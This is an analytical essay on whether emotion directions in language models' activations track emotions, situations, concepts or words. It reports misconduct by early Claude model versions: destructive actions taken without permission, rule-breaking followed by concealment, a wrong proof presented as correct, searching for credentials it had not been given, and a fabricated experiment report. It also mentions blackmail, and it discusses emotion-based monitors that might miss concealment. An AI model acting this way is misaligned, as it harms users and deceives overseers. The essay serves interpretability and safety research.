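Suppose a model's activity at each token consists of three numbers, and every emotion direction lies in the plane of the first two. Each emotion direction then gives the same reading for the activities (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5), because the third number adds nothing to the dot product. If the third number represents the presence of an observer, the emotion readings cannot show whether the model has detected one.

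A situation's direction can also lie partly in the plane. If "desperate" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and "few options left" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), moving the activity by 1.0 along either direction raises the reading on the other by 0.6. The "desperate" direction would therefore correlate with the situation, and steering along it would influence any behaviour that depends on the situation, even if the model made no use of desperation as such. Peiris calls this steering with a proxy, and expects it to fail wherever the situation or its usual emotion occurs without the other.

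Real models can hold a lot of information that emotion readings miss. The recipe subtracts the average over all emotions, so the 171 directions add up to zero and span at most 170 dimensions. At least 4,438 of the 4,608 dimensions in Gemma 2 27B are therefore at right angles to all of them. The cleaning step may make the readings miss more, since it removes the main ways in which activity varies across ordinary assistant dialogues. If one of those also carries information about the task, such as its difficulty, the cleaned directions lose that too. The geometry is sound, but the dimensions that the readings miss may contain nothing important for misbehaviour.

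### Destructive actions and pleasant emotions

Anthropic studied programming sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview had, without permission, done something hard to undo, such as deleting files. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. When they added the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction, the model deliberated less often and took more destructive actions. Adding directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did adding persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical".

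Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern. Steps before a destructive action had higher readings on pleasant emotions, and lower readings on unpleasant emotions and traits related to rigour, than steps before a pause for thought. Anthropic's researchers found the role of pleasant emotions somewhat unexpected, and suggest a parallel with people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when in a bad mood.

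Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet they have the same effect. Peiris thinks this makes sense if both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That is possible, but a shared effect is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

The experiment also does not establish whether pleasantness explains the lack of deliberation. Low arousal could explain it just as well, because the pleasant emotions that Anthropic names, peaceful and relaxed, are low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are high in it. Steering with excitement, which is pleasant but high in arousal, and with gloom, which is unpleasant but low in arousal, would help to separate the two explanations.

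Another comparison fits Peiris's view better. When Anthropic ran the base model and the trained model on matching text, the emotion readings were mostly similar, but the trained model had higher readings on traits related to rigour. If training taught the model to think before acting, as the researchers suggest, the emotion directions registered little of that change.

The result has practical consequences whichever view is right. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding "calm" reduced cheating and blackmail. A developer who concluded from this that models should be made calmer could have made this version of Mythos Preview more destructive. An alarm triggered only by readings of desperation or frustration would have missed many of the destructive actions.

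### Shortcuts and a wrong proof

Anthropic also followed emotion readings while Mythos Preview worked on tasks it could not complete. In one, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that was unprovable as stated. The "desperate" reading rose during its genuine attempts and stayed high as it kept trying and wrote that it was stuck. The reading fell when the model settled on a trivial case, setting the free variables to zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the reading rose again when it briefly doubted the approach. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

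Peiris argues that the readings track the agent's situation as it runs out of options, has a plan, faces a threat to that plan and presents finished work. The "desperate" reading falls once the agent has a path, legitimate or not. On this account, the situation produces both the reading and the shortcut, so the reading need not help cause the shortcut.

The sequence fits the functional emotions view just as well, because a desperate person also feels relief on finding a way out, even a dishonest one. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof anomalous on that view because the model has achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, since satisfaction depends on what they believe they have achieved. The reading on the "satisfied" direction would be surprising only if the model represented its proof as wrong at the time. Even then, the direction might be responding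 to the confident tone of the text the model was about to write.

In a second task, a tool for running commands returned no output, and the model tried to get round the problem 847 times. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, the "desperate" reading built gradually, and the "sorry" reading rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology. The model had labelled one of its attempts a "desperate hack" in a code comment, so these readings partly reflect feelings already visible in the text.

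Both of these are single transcripts. Anthropic averaged over 40 examples of another problem, "answer thrashing", in which the model tries to write one word, writes a different one and keeps failing to correct it. The "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" readings jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the struggle and returned to normal when the model recovered. The "safe", "content" and "calm" readings did the reverse. The average is more reliable than a single transcript, but it does not help to choose between the views, because a stubborn character and a model that keeps writing the wrong word both fail repeatedly without changing course.

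### Preferred tasks and arousal

Anthropic had four Claude models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks and took emotion readings at the last token before the reply. Across the four models, preference had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.43 with the readings' position on the arousal axis and −0.14 to 0.22 with their position on the valence axis. In Claude Opus 4.6, "surprised" and "enraged" tied for the strongest correlation with preference, at 0.44. In Mythos Preview, tasks with high "indifferent" or "resigned" readings were among the least preferred.

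In the earlier study of 64 activities, by contrast, pleasant emotions predicted preference. The two results do not contradict each other, because the newer tasks were mostly everyday requests and the researchers took the readings at a different point. But they show that a reading can predict a model's choices without being evidence that the model finds the task pleasant. Anthropic concludes that the models represent heightened engagement with the tasks they prefer, probably because many of those tasks are challenging or help someone in difficulty.

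Peiris cites this result to illustrate the projection argument. The argument fits particularly well with the finding that, when the researchers asked Mythos Preview which task would be most helpful, "desperate" was the emotion that correlated best with its choices, at 0.48. The obvious explanation is that desperate people need help most. The reading would then reflect the user's circumstances, and perhaps no state of the assistant. Supporters of emotion directions can accept this, since their directions respond to anyone's emotions, but it means the number can't simply be taken as the assistant's own reaction.

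### Concealment without emotion readings

The card also describes two sessions in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Anthropic analysed these sessions with two other tools. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into many features without a list of concepts chosen in advance, and researchers then label the features by checking what activates them. An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activity in words, and it sometimes invents details.

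Peiris compares which tools Anthropic reported for each kind of misbehaviour:

| Behaviour | Emotion directions | Autoencoder features | Verbal descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Readings and steering | Reported | Reported |
| Concealment | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Shortcuts after repeated failure | Readings | Not reported | Not reported |

During the concealment, features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. In one of the sessions, the verbaliser produced text about growing excitement while the model worked out how to get round the rule, then strategic language once the model began to hide its actions. Peiris suspects the emotion readings would have been flat during the concealment. If so, an emotion-based monitor would miss some of the most worrying behaviour in the card.

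Peiris acknowledges, though, that Anthropic may have taken these readings without reporting them, so their absence does not show that they were low. It is also reasonable to expect some response, because the list of 171 emotions includes "guilty", "paranoid", "suspicious" and "vigilant", which all suit a character with something to hide. The autoencoder's features can also represent emotions as well as situations. In another session, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. Anthropic found that a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active as the model considered emptying them.

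### Changes in tone and changes in behaviour

Peiris misreports the original steering experiments in a way that matters for the argument. On the summing task, Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding "desperate" increased cheating but left the wording composed, and that adding "calm" eliminated the cheating. Peiris first describes the desperation result correctly, but later, when discussing what developers should do, writes that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, and warns that steering towards calm might also change only the tone.

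Peiris makes a different argument in the earlier passage. Adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" both led to cheating, but only subtracting "calm" made the model sound agitated. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, more of it should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. But the difference in tone does not show what the direction represents, because people can act out of desperation while keeping their composure, particularly when they are writing code. In the blackmail tests, adding "desperate" did make the model's reasoning frantic.

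### Can the two views be separated?

Peiris objects that the functional emotions view is hard to falsify because it can explain destructive actions by pleasant emotions, cheating by desperation, and concealment, presumably, by some other emotion. Peiris's own view has the same weakness. It explains destructive actions by a clear path and cheating by a lack of options. If frustration had increased destructive actions, it could have explained that too, as an agent under pressure taking extreme measures. Peiris lists features of situations that might matter, but does not extract directions for them or predict how strongly each should affect a particular behaviour.

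A more basic difficulty is that an emotion concept may largely be a summary of situations. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their directions respond to expressions of an emotion, to people known to feel it and to situations likely to provoke it, and they call what these share an emotion concept. Their stories convey feelings partly through circumstances, and their 171 words include "stuck" and "trapped", which describe a predicament at least as much as a feeling. Psychologists who favour appraisal theories think human emotions also arise from judgements about a situation, such as how much control a person has over it. If "desperate" here means only a judgement of this kind, the two views differ mainly in wording.

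Emotions and situations can still be separated, because people react differently to the same events. The story set does this in part. One of its topics is a tenant who receives an eviction notice, and every emotion has stories on that topic, including "calm" and "hopeful", so the "desperate" direction cannot simply represent eviction. But the writing model could add circumstances that suited each emotion. The desperate tenant may have no savings, while the hopeful one has a friend with a spare room. A better test would fix the number of options the character has left and vary only the reaction, then fix the reaction and vary the number of options.

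The views also make different causal claims. On the functional emotions view, the situation leads to cheating through the model's representation of desperation, so preventing the "desperate" reading from rising should reduce cheating. On Peiris's view, the situation causes both the reading and the cheating. The same intervention should then have little effect, except to the extent that the direction overlaps with the model's representation of the situation.

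### Peiris's proposed test

Peiris proposes taking emotion readings and autoencoder features from the same episodes, starting with the two cases of concealment. If the emotion readings stay flat while the features for concealment are strongly active, the emotion directions don't capture something relevant to the behaviour. If both rise together, the emotional interpretation remains plausible. Anthropic had already used both tools on Mythos Preview's answers about its own circumstances, so the comparison should need little new work. Peiris would also use both tools in war games, citing a study by Kenneth Payne in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises.

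The comparison would help researchers decide what to monitor, but it would show less about causes than Peiris suggests. If the 171 readings at each token are normally distributed, about four will be more than two standard deviations above their means by chance, so researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as flat. Peiris also expects functional emotions to persist from when the model breaks the rule to when it hides what it did. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that their readings follow the current words and do not persist, so a change partway through an episode would be compatible with both views.

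An active feature may not cause the behaviour it accompanies. In one session, the model searched for login credentials that it had not been given. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code at that point, the model searched less, because it more often recognised the danger and refused.

Peiris also proposes checking when features related to cheating become active in the tasks that the model could not complete. If they become active before the "desperate" reading rises, or at the same time, Peiris would conclude that desperation only accompanies the situation. But a person usually sees that the options are running out before becoming desperate, and may think of cheating before desperation leads them to cheat. The order of events therefore cannot rule out that the situation leads to cheating by way of desperation.

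For the third part, which is geometric, Peiris suggests calculating the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion directions, as Anthropic did for the feature for risky code. Anthropic found that the ten directions most similar to that feature were all for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at a similarity of 0.13. That overlap is small but probably not due to chance, since two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's would typically have a similarity of about 0.015.

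A feature can lie within the space spanned by the emotion directions even if its similarity to each one is low. For example, a feature with a similarity of 0.1 to each of 100 directions at right angles to one another lies entirely within their span, because the squares of those similarities add up to one. Researchers should therefore measure how much of a concealment feature remains after they remove the part that lies within the span of the emotion directions, and compare that with the result for random features.

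### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports the closest thing to this test. During most of the later training, the company ran probes for dishonesty, emotions and other concerns on every transcript. It then examined many of the flagged transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that describes a model's activity in words.

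A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model found a finished solution in a project's history and used it without telling the user. The second tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented its stated justification as a rationalisation. A probe for "feeling anxious" flagged a conversation with a furious user. The model's visible reasoning was sympathetic, but the tool's descriptions portrayed the user as manipulative and abusive.

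The first case shows that an emotion probe can respond during an undisclosed shortcut, contrary to the strongest version of Peiris's worry. But few people would have predicted boredom, and Anthropic chose the example from transcripts that its probes had already flagged, so it cannot show how many similar cases the emotion probes missed. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can contain invented details, and it does not compare the two tools' results token by token, as Peiris's test would require.

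For Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers used the natural language autoencoder to study the internal activity behind misbehaviour. In one session, an early version of the model claimed to have tested two computer game strategies against each other, although it could not run them. The tool described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. That description contains no emotional language, as Peiris might expect, but Anthropic does not give emotion readings for the same passage.

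## The view that calling a direction an emotion needs separate proof

Supporters of emotion directions and Peiris disagree about what the "desperate" direction represents, but both can accept that its readings sometimes rise before misbehaviour and that steering along it changes what a model does. A third view is that neither finding justifies the name. A direction may predict and change behaviour while representing something other than the emotion it is named after, so the name needs separate evidence.

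*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how this can happen with a direction meant to capture reasoning. Researchers might take a model's average activity when it answers logic questions correctly and subtract its average activity when it answers wrongly. If nearly all the wrong answers come from questions with the same correct label, the difference mainly captures a preference for one label over the other. Steering along it may change many answers without improving the model's reasoning. An effect on behaviour also doesn't identify a unique direction, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors pointing in different directions had equivalent effects on the behaviour of two models.

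### A name as a hypothesis

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can use the test to predict sweating without a theory of why it works. But the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is only one possible explanation of the correlation. The test might instead measure academic ambition, for example, since ambitious students also have reason to sweat over a failed exam.

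More evidence can help distinguish anxiety from ambition. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, but hardly at all with their career aims or social class, so ambition now looks unlikely. Even so, Cronbach and Meehl hold that researchers can adopt such an interpretation but never show that it is correct.

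"Desperate" readings correlate with blackmail, but that alone doesn't show that the direction measures desperation. It could instead measure urgency, general unpleasantness or a lack of options. The rise in readings during repeated failure fits all of these explanations, but blackmail fell when researchers added the "sad" direction, which counts against general unpleasantness.

A measure can also fail by correlating too highly with measures of something else. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) discusses a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with parts of a general mental ability test at 0.29 to 0.48. These results were no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

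Campbell and Fiske also warn that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. In one study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst as measured with an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on a second test. The wheel was probably measuring, in large part, how much the animals tended to run. Sofroniew and colleagues built all 171 directions from stories by the same writing model, so some of the similarity between directions may also come from the method. Separating the effect of the emotion from that of the method requires at least two emotions and two methods. A "desperate" direction built from stories should agree better with a "desperate" direction built from people's diaries than with an "afraid" direction built from the same stories.

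Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, show how giving a measurement the wrong name can cause harm. Some American healthcare programmes choose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that cost reflects need. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such system were Black. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Even a system that predicts costs accurately can fail in this way if it treats cost as need.

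Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and distinguish whether a measurement is useful from what it means. An alarm based on the "desperate" direction could be useful under any name if people use it only in situations like those where researchers tested it. The name matters when they rely on it elsewhere. If a model acts desperately while it has plenty of options, someone who believes the alarm detects desperation will expect it to work, but someone who believes it detects a lack of options will not.

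### A valence direction put to the test

Li and colleagues applied these ideas by asking whether a direction related to reward measures the valence of what has just happened, meaning how good or bad it was. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov had earlier found that training models on mazes produces such directions, which also affect behaviour outside the maze.

In their task, a model makes 15 moves through an 11-by-11 maze that it receives only as text. One type of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carries the model onto one of these tiles. In half the runs, the model receives a message three steps earlier identifying which type of tile it will land on. After the wind, the maze program reports the change in score, either as a number or in a sentence such as "The wind event added fifteen points to your score". The researchers could vary the wording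 of the result and whether the model had advance notice of it, while keeping the result itself the same.

The researchers used four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-oss-20B. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring points. For each model, they computed a difference of means between good and bad outcomes on 100 maze layouts and took readings on 200 others. Every model correctly answered all questions about whether the score had gone up or down, so failures to understand the score report cannot explain the results.

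The main statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome has a higher reading than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 50%, so a direction that scores 70% has an advantage of 20 percentage points over chance. If it scores 60% after conditions change, it has kept half that advantage. The first two columns of figures below show how much of its advantage each direction kept. The last column shows how much each direction added to a prediction of the points still to come, as a share of the total variance the prediction explained.

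| Model | Built on numbers, read on sentences | Built with warnings, read without | Share of explained variance in future points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 161% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 97% | 55% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 97% | 40% | 30% |

The directions passed the test of convergent validity, since changing a number to a sentence made little difference. But some were weak measures to begin with. In Qwen3-4B the probability was only 67% with numbers and 65% with sentences, compared with 94% and 93% in GPT-oss-20B. Gemma's ratio of 161% comes from a rise from 58% to 63%, and these figures are too close to chance for the ratio to mean much. In some models the directions also transferred less well from sentences to numbers, and Gemma's kept only 37%.

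The direction did poorly on the test of discriminant validity. If it measures how good the outcome was, a warning should not matter once the model has the result. But in Qwen3-4B, a direction built on runs with warnings separated good from bad outcomes 83% of the time in other runs with warnings and only 58% of the time in runs without them.

Part of this drop occurs because outcomes are harder to read without a warning, with any direction. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction built on runs without warnings reached only 67% on such runs. Measured against that figure, the direction built with warnings kept about half of the available advantage instead of a quarter. By the same measure, it kept about half in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, four-fifths in the copy trained on mazes, and all of it in Gemma. The direction does depend on warnings, but the table exaggerates the mismatch between directions.

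Li and colleagues also edited finished transcripts. Swapping the warnings of good and bad outcomes slightly reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes in Qwen3-4B one turn after the wind. Replacing the report of where the model landed reduced the difference by only 18%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that the warning outweighs the outcome, because the transcripts gave the landing place only as coordinates and never reported the score. The warning was therefore the only sentence that stated directly whether the outcome was good, and a direction that measured valence might depend on it just as heavily.

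Results for nomological validity, or fit with theory, were mixed. A measure of anticipated value should separate good prospects from bad ones more strongly as the event approaches. This separation grew in three of the four original models but shrank in Gemma. The direction should also help predict how many points the model can still expect. Li and colleagues decided in advance that it should contribute at least 10% of the explained variance, and only the copy trained on mazes met this standard.

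Finally, the researchers tested whether the direction causes the model's behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, they pushed the activity along the direction by the amount that a bad warning normally shifts it. This changed 3.8% of moves, while equal pushes in eight random directions each changed at most 1%. Steering therefore had an effect, but a real bad warning changed about 41% of moves. Removing the direction only reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad warnings from 0.313 to 0.303. When the researchers removed outcome directions at three layers, the difference fell by 2% in the original model and 19% in the copy trained on mazes. They intervened only at the token where the model chose its move, so information about the warning could still have reached the decision by other routes.

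The direction is related to outcomes and can influence moves, but the evidence does not support calling it the valence of what happened. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, that conclusion depends on how valence is defined. Many theories of emotion hold that expectations affect how good an outcome seems, and a pay rise someone has known about for months may well please them less than a surprise one. If valence is defined that way, a warning should change the reading.

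These results show that a direction can steer a model and still work when the wording changes, yet fail other tests that its name implies. The directions come from mazes and small models, so the results do not show that the "desperate" direction in Claude has the wrong name. Anyone testing "desperate" in the same way would have to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the reading. For example, they would have to decide whether a model that was told in advance that its task is impossible should be less desperate when it fails.

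### The objection from affective science

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford argue that emotions have two main functions in people. Emotions interpret situations, by marking what is threatening or important, and they reorganise how a person processes information. A frightened person focuses more narrowly on the threat, decides faster, remembers emotional material better, and becomes more motivated to escape. These changes are part of the fear itself and last for the length of the episode.

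Goldenberg and Gross think that something can have an emotion without a body, a facial expression or conscious feeling. In their view, even a group can have one if a shared threat narrows its attention and speeds up its decisions. They therefore allow that a language model could have emotions, but conclude that the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has not shown that the model has any.

They find partial support for the first function. Claude responds to the emotional significance of a situation; for example, the "afraid" reading rises with the dose of a painkiller. But they object to treating a consistent internal pattern for each emotion as evidence of a distinct emotional state. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent, specific pattern of active regions for each type of emotion in people, and the same emotion varies between people and occasions. They argue that a consistent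 "fear" direction looks more like knowledge of what the word means than an emotional state.

The comparison with brains is weaker than it seems. A difference of means yields one direction per emotion however much the individual cases vary, just as a country has one average height however much its people differ. Finding a "fear" direction therefore does not show that fear looks the same inside the model every time. A direction is also not comparable to activity in one brain region, because it is spread across thousands of numbers. But the objection does apply to anyone who treats the direction's existence as proof of an emotional state.

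On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence mixed, although their argument denies that any reorganisation takes place. They point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure and that emotion representations influence the output as any other part of the context would. The record is different for each of the changes they look for:

- **Attention.** Nobody has shown that it narrows, but the fixed structure does not rule it out. How much an attention head copies from each earlier token depends on the residual stream, which steering changes. Goldenberg and Gross cite no measurements of attention in the model.
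- **Speed.** A model cannot hurry through a single token, but it can act after less reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so when researchers added "peaceful" or "relaxed". This is a change in how the model reaches decisions, though not the one that fear produces in people.
- **Motivation.** Steering changed which tasks Claude chose and how often it resorted to blackmail. Goldenberg and Gross regard such results as effects on output, which do not establish a change in the process behind it.
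- **Duration.** Sofroniew and colleagues found that their readings follow the current words, which counts against an emotional episode.

Newer evidence is relevant to the last two. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had seven open models describe two imaginary zones with meaningless names. Each model then reprocessed its finished text while the researchers steered it along a pleasant or unpleasant direction, but only during the passages about one zone. They then switched off the steering and asked the model to choose a zone. Five of the seven models showed a robust preference in line with the steering. The text was identical in every condition, and the only difference was in the stored results of earlier processing, which attention heads use when the model writes new tokens.

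An induced state can therefore affect a later choice without showing in the words. But the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, and it also appeared in predictions of what a third person would choose. The models seem to have stored that a zone was pleasant. This lasting effect on choice is not much like a mood, which would influence decisions about other things too.

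The dispute is partly about what "emotion" means, and no experiment can settle that. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two researchers, one who counts only physical attacks as aggressiveness and one who also counts suppressed hostility. The same results can convince one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. Sofroniew and colleagues define a functional emotion by behaviour and the representations behind it, while Goldenberg and Gross require a reorganisation of processing. Evidence that a model has emotions under the first definition may therefore do little to show that it has them under the second.

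### Explaining behaviour with an emotion concept

This objection does not rule out the method, because a direction only has to represent the concept of an emotion to be used for measurement. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their directions as encoding "the broad concept of a particular emotion" (quoted in Barenholtz, 2026, *World Properties without World Models*). Their term "functional emotions" implies more, but measurement does not depend on that stronger claim.

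A model can have a direction for a concept even if that concept is not a state the model can be in. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) computes directions for mathematical concepts the same way as for 48 emotions, but nobody would take a mathematical direction as evidence that the model was in a mathematical state.

A concept can still affect behaviour. A novelist writing about a desperate man thinks about desperation without needing to feel desperate, and this helps explain why the man robs a shop in the next chapter. But what an AI assistant writes can be an action, such as sending an email or submitting code, so a threat that suits a desperate character can become a real threat.

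Saying that desperation made a model cheat can therefore mean two things. As an explanation by emotion, it means that the model was in a state that changed how it processed information, and that cheating was one result. The model should then also consider fewer alternatives, decide sooner and carry these tendencies into unrelated tasks for a while. As an explanation by concept, it means that a representation of desperation was active and the model produced behaviour it had learned to associate with desperate characters. Its behaviour should then match popular beliefs about desperate people even where those beliefs are wrong. Neither explanation concerns what the state feels like, which *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) treats as a separate question from the state's causal role.

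Some explanations of behaviour need only the concept, while others depend on an emotion:

| Explanation | If the direction represents only a concept |
|---|---|
| Adding "desperate" made the model cheat or blackmail more often | Survives, because it concerns the effect of a representation |
| The reply was warm because a "loving" representation was active beforehand | Survives, if interventions confirm the effect |
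| The model chose a task because it enjoys it | Weakens to a claim that the model associates the task with something pleasant |
| The model was desperate throughout a long task | Fails without evidence of a lasting state |
| The model will be reckless in its next task because it is still desperate | Fails for the same reason |

The surviving explanations are enough for much of what safety researchers want. If activating the concept of desperation leads to blackmail, developers have a reason to monitor it whether or not the model has an emotion. But the remedy may depend on whether the direction is called an emotion or a concept. Developers might look for ways to help the model recover from a stressful episode if they are dealing with an emotion. For a concept, they might instead train the model on examples of people who stay honest in desperate situations, so that the model no longer associates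 desperation with cheating.

### Sleepy and tired models

The original list of 171 words, which Hollowell reprints in full, shows why the name matters. It includes "sleepy", "tired", "sluggish", "droopy" and "worn out", which describe bodily states at least as much as emotions. Their directions come from the same recipe as the one for "desperate". When Hollowell sorted the directions in Gemma 2 27B into ten groups, "droopy", "sleepy", "sluggish" and "tired" made up one group. Group boundaries shifted between runs, so this group may not be stable, but the model clearly represents these words as similar.

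Suppose that the "tired" reading rises late in a long programming session, that the model then starts skipping checks, and that adding the direction makes it skip more. Supporters offer the same kinds of evidence for desperation. But a language model does not need sleep, and its weights do not wear out during a session, so it would be false to say that it skipped the checks because it was tired in the ordinary sense. It may instead have been following a pattern from human writing, in which people work less carefully at the end of a long day.

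This difference affects which remedies might work. Leaving the model idle overnight would not help, because nothing in it recovers. Falsely telling it that it had just slept well might help, because that would change the text the model continues. Starting a new conversation might also help, by removing the signs of a long day's work.

The same method produces the "tired" and "desperate" directions, so a successful extraction, a high reading and an effect of steering cannot by themselves show that "desperate" names a state of the model while "tired" names only a concept. People don't take "tired" literally because they know that a model has no body. No equally obvious fact stops them from taking "desperate" literally, and a model that faces replacement or an impossible test even seems to have something to be desperate about.

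A direction built from stories about an emotion might capture the words that accompany the emotion rather than the concept itself. Stories about grief, for example, share vocabulary. Barenholtz shows that lists of numbers that represent individual words the same way in every context can often identify the emotion in a story that never names it.

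## Do the readings follow emotion or emotional words?

An emotion direction can depend on vocabulary in two ways. First, the "afraid" direction might respond to words that often accompany fear, such as "trembling", whether or not anyone in the text is afraid. Second, steering along the direction might change behaviour just by making certain words more likely, because a model's later output depends on what it has already written. Both are forms of lexical overlap, in which the text used to derive a direction shares vocabulary with the text or output used to test it.

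If a direction responds only to words, a high reading before blackmail may be caused by words like "please" and "deadline" in the prompt. Steering that works only through words would not show that a representation of desperation normally affects what the model does.

### What a ban on emotion words leaves in

The ban on emotion words in Sofroniew and colleagues' stories still lets a frightened character tremble. The effect of such words is easiest to see in a direction built from static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that tokens start with before any layer has run. A word's static embedding is the same in every context, so averaging embeddings over stories amounts to counting words. The difference of means becomes

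v = sum over all words of (the word's share of the text in this emotion's stories − its share in all stories) × (the word's embedding)

Suppose "trembling" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in the "afraid" stories and 4 of every 10,000 words overall. Its embedding then enters the direction with a weight of 0.0016, the difference between the two rates. Banning the word "afraid" from those stories doesn't remove the weights on "trembling", "footsteps" and "dark". Models also learn similar embeddings for words that occur in similar contexts, so a direction made from "trembling" can give a high reading on the word "afraid" even if it appears in none of the stories.

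In later layers, the activity at each token also depends on the surrounding text, so the formula no longer holds exactly. The Tylenol test, which changed only the dose, shows that a direction can respond to meaning in these layers, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary reading comes from vocabulary.

### Vignettes without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether models can recognise emotions in texts that contain no emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes about eight emotions: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes in each of three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, follows a bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. The vignettes describe circumstances and behaviour but no inner states. In one, a woman's table is laid for two, with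 a man's photo and a small urn across from her seat.

Each vignette has a matched neutral control. A month later, Keeman (2026) released a larger set in *AIPsy-Affect*, with 192 vignettes and 192 controls. To make each control, Keeman kept the vignette's characters, objects, setting, approximate length and sentence structure, and replaced whatever made the situation emotional with something routine. In one vignette about rage, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the control, the fund has grown by 4%, and the father picks up his phone to check the account and then updates a spreadsheet. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long.

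The first study used base and instruction-trained versions of three models: Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Keeman prompted each model to name the emotion in a text and trained simple classifiers on the model's activity at the last token before the answer. The comparison texts were 80 descriptions of emotional events that do contain emotion words. As in Li and colleagues' maze tests, the figures below give the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of the right kind above one of another kind, so 50% is chance.

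| Model | Detecting emotion, no emotion words | Naming it, with emotion words | Naming it, no emotion words | Trained with emotion words, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 100% | 99.9% | 93.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 94.3% |
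| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% | 92.1% |

Detection of whether a vignette was emotional was almost perfect in every model, and reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Naming the emotion was harder without emotion words, especially in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models have separate mechanisms for detecting emotion, which works without emotion words, and for naming it, which partly relies on them.

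The results show that models don't find emotion in a text only by spotting words like "furious". They are weaker evidence for two mechanisms. One mechanism could produce the same gap, because distinguishing eight emotions using 12 examples of each is harder than distinguishing emotional from neutral text using 96 examples of each. Keeman also copied activity from texts with emotion words into the model while it processed vignettes about other emotions, and counted a success when the model's answer shifted towards the copied text's emotion. All 17 attempts succeeded. By that definition, the copied activity carried a specific emotion, but Keeman interprets it as carrying only a general signal that something emotional was happening.

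The vignettes also contain words that merely accompany an emotion, and the classifier could detect grief from a word like "urn" as well as from "grief" itself. Keeman tested whether the classifier was responding to vivid writing by giving it 24 detailed, neutral descriptions of things like watchmaking and tidal flats. In the Llama 1B instruct model, the classifier gave these an average probability of 4% of being emotional and misclassified none. But such descriptions are unlikely to mention urns or emptied accounts, so they do not test whether words of that kind explain the result.

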